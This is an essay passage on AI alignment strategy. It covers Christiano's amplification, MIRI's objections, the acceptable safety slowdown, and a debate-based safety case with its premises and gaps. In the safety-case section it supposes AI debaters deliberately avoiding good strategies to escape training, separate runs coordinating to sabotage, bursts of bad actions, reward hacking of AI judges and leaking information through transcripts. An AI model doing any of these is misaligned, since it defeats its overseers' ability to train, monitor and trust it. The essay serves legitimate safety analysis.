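*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an essay by someone who is not an alignment researcher, concluded that four years of progress had favoured Christiano's predictions. Abilities had grown gradually, and the AI companies' main argument for safety was that each model would differ little from the last, so they could update their methods as they went. One reader replied that steady progress does not mean steadily growing danger. If the danger is max(0, x), and x starts at −50 and rises by 1 a month, the danger stays at zero for 50 months before it starts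 to rise, and nobody could predict that rise from four years of good results.

Another reader reported that Christiano himself now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which he defines as a four-year doubling of output before the first one-year doubling. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Amodei has since said AI is advancing drastically faster because it increasingly helps build its successors. Past models may have differed little enough for developers to keep up, but if the pace has changed, that is weaker evidence about future models.

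### Alternatives and the price of safety

Christiano argued in 2018 that many of the difficulties with amplification would also affect its rivals. He said that researchers in agent foundations, MIRI's theoretical work on how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, would still have to work out which kinds of optimization are dangerous and how to get a system to do X and only X. He thought they might avoid these problems by giving up large-scale machine learning, but that this would be a very serious handicap. Soares was more sympathetic to this kind of work, though he expected it to take a century at the pace of the previous decade.

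An objection that applies equally to every approach is a reason to worry about alignment, but not to abandon amplification for something else. Soares said he might become hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated plans, even if he doubted each one. With n independent plans that each have a chance p of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each plan independently has a 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 14% with five plans and 95% with a hundred. The benefit of having more plans mostly disappears if they all fail for the same reason, which is what Soares feared about plans that ignore the sharp left turn.

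People also disagree about how much of a slowdown is acceptable for the sake of safety. According to AI Impacts, Christiano cared more than MIRI did about keeping aligned AI competitive. He was stricter than Yudkowsky, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much. If the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold every year, a scheme that needs s times as much computing reaches that ability log₁₀ s years late, which is one year if s is 10, about 1.3 years if s is 20, and six years if s is a million. In December 2022, Christiano guessed that worried developers would delay by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his typical bad scenario. On these figures, developers might accept a tenfold slowdown if the danger were obvious, but probably not if it were subtle.

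Dai pointed out that a partly successful scheme could make matters worse. Because amplification looks plausibly safe, a government at war or a company under pressure might use it before anyone had solved its less obvious problems. He accepted that this objection could apply to all safety work, but thought it was especially relevant to a scheme whose dangers are hard to explain to policymakers.

### What a formal defence looks like

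The most detailed attempt to list a defender's premises concerns debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its example, a company uses a slightly superhuman AI for research in an offline datacentre. The AI works for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a report, and then the company resets the datacentre.

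| Premise | Proposed support | Main gaps in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play nearly as well as they can | A proof that good, efficient players exist, and signs that further training brings little gain | No reliable way to show that a debater isn't avoiding good strategies so that training won't reinforce them |
| Debaters who play this well rarely give wrong answers | A proof about the debate rules, and tests of human judges | No evidence that relevant questions are stable enough, and little knowledge of judges' systematic errors |
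| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training during use | Evidence that this training is frequent enough and reaches every copy |
| A small share of errors cannot cause a disaster | Limits on what the AI can reach, and an estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | The AI's separate runs might coordinate, and the argument fails where one error can do great harm |

The argument needs all four premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be 41%. Buhl and colleagues left two of the evidence boxes in their diagram empty, including one for stability. They concluded that the argument was not strong with current techniques, though they thought it could become one of several independent arguments for a system's safety.

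The last premise is easier to satisfy if errors are independent. Suppose the AI takes 10,000 actions in each run, an average of 0.1% are bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. With independent errors, a run has ten bad actions on average, and the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million. But an AI that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and takes 1,000 bad actions in the next has the same average error rate. Resetting the datacentre and continuing to train the AI are meant to prevent this, so the argument depends on both working.

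Later research has filled some of the gaps. The prover-estimator proof came soon afterwards, but both it and the later protocol by Li and colleagues depend on stability. For the safety case, a lack of stability makes the prover-estimator method less useful but not necessarily unsafe. Lechner and colleagues argue that theorists have concentrated on which answers a judge can certify and should ask what training can teach a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides some evidence that debate makes models less likely to exploit flaws in an AI judge's grading, but it leaves deception and tasks without automatic checks to future work. The safety case also relies on models to simulate human judges, but in experiments by Carro and colleagues, AI judges gained less consistently from debate than people did.

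Even if all of this worked, honesty might not be enough. Buhl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it is correct, and they list the step from honest answers to aligned actions as an open problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) identifies one way that step could fail. Debaters could follow the rules and tell the truth but use the transcript to disclose information they should not.

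*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for tending to use safety cases to justify systems that already exist. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. If a company wrote the safety case for debate only after training, it would discover the missing evidence when it was already under pressure to release the model.

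### Use at the leading laboratories

Scalable oversight is the family of methods that includes amplification and debate. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, though they acknowledged progress in limited experiments. Laboratories may use these methods without saying so publicly, but outsiders have no production record to judge them by. Interpretability is further along, since Anthropic already uses it in audits before release.

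The need for better oversight has come sooner than researchers expected, and in a different form. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human reviewers long before experts become unable to understand it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. One OpenAI researcher said that staff now had little choice but to have another copy of the model read the first copy's output. This resembles the amplification step, but without any of the safeguards Christiano thought it would need.
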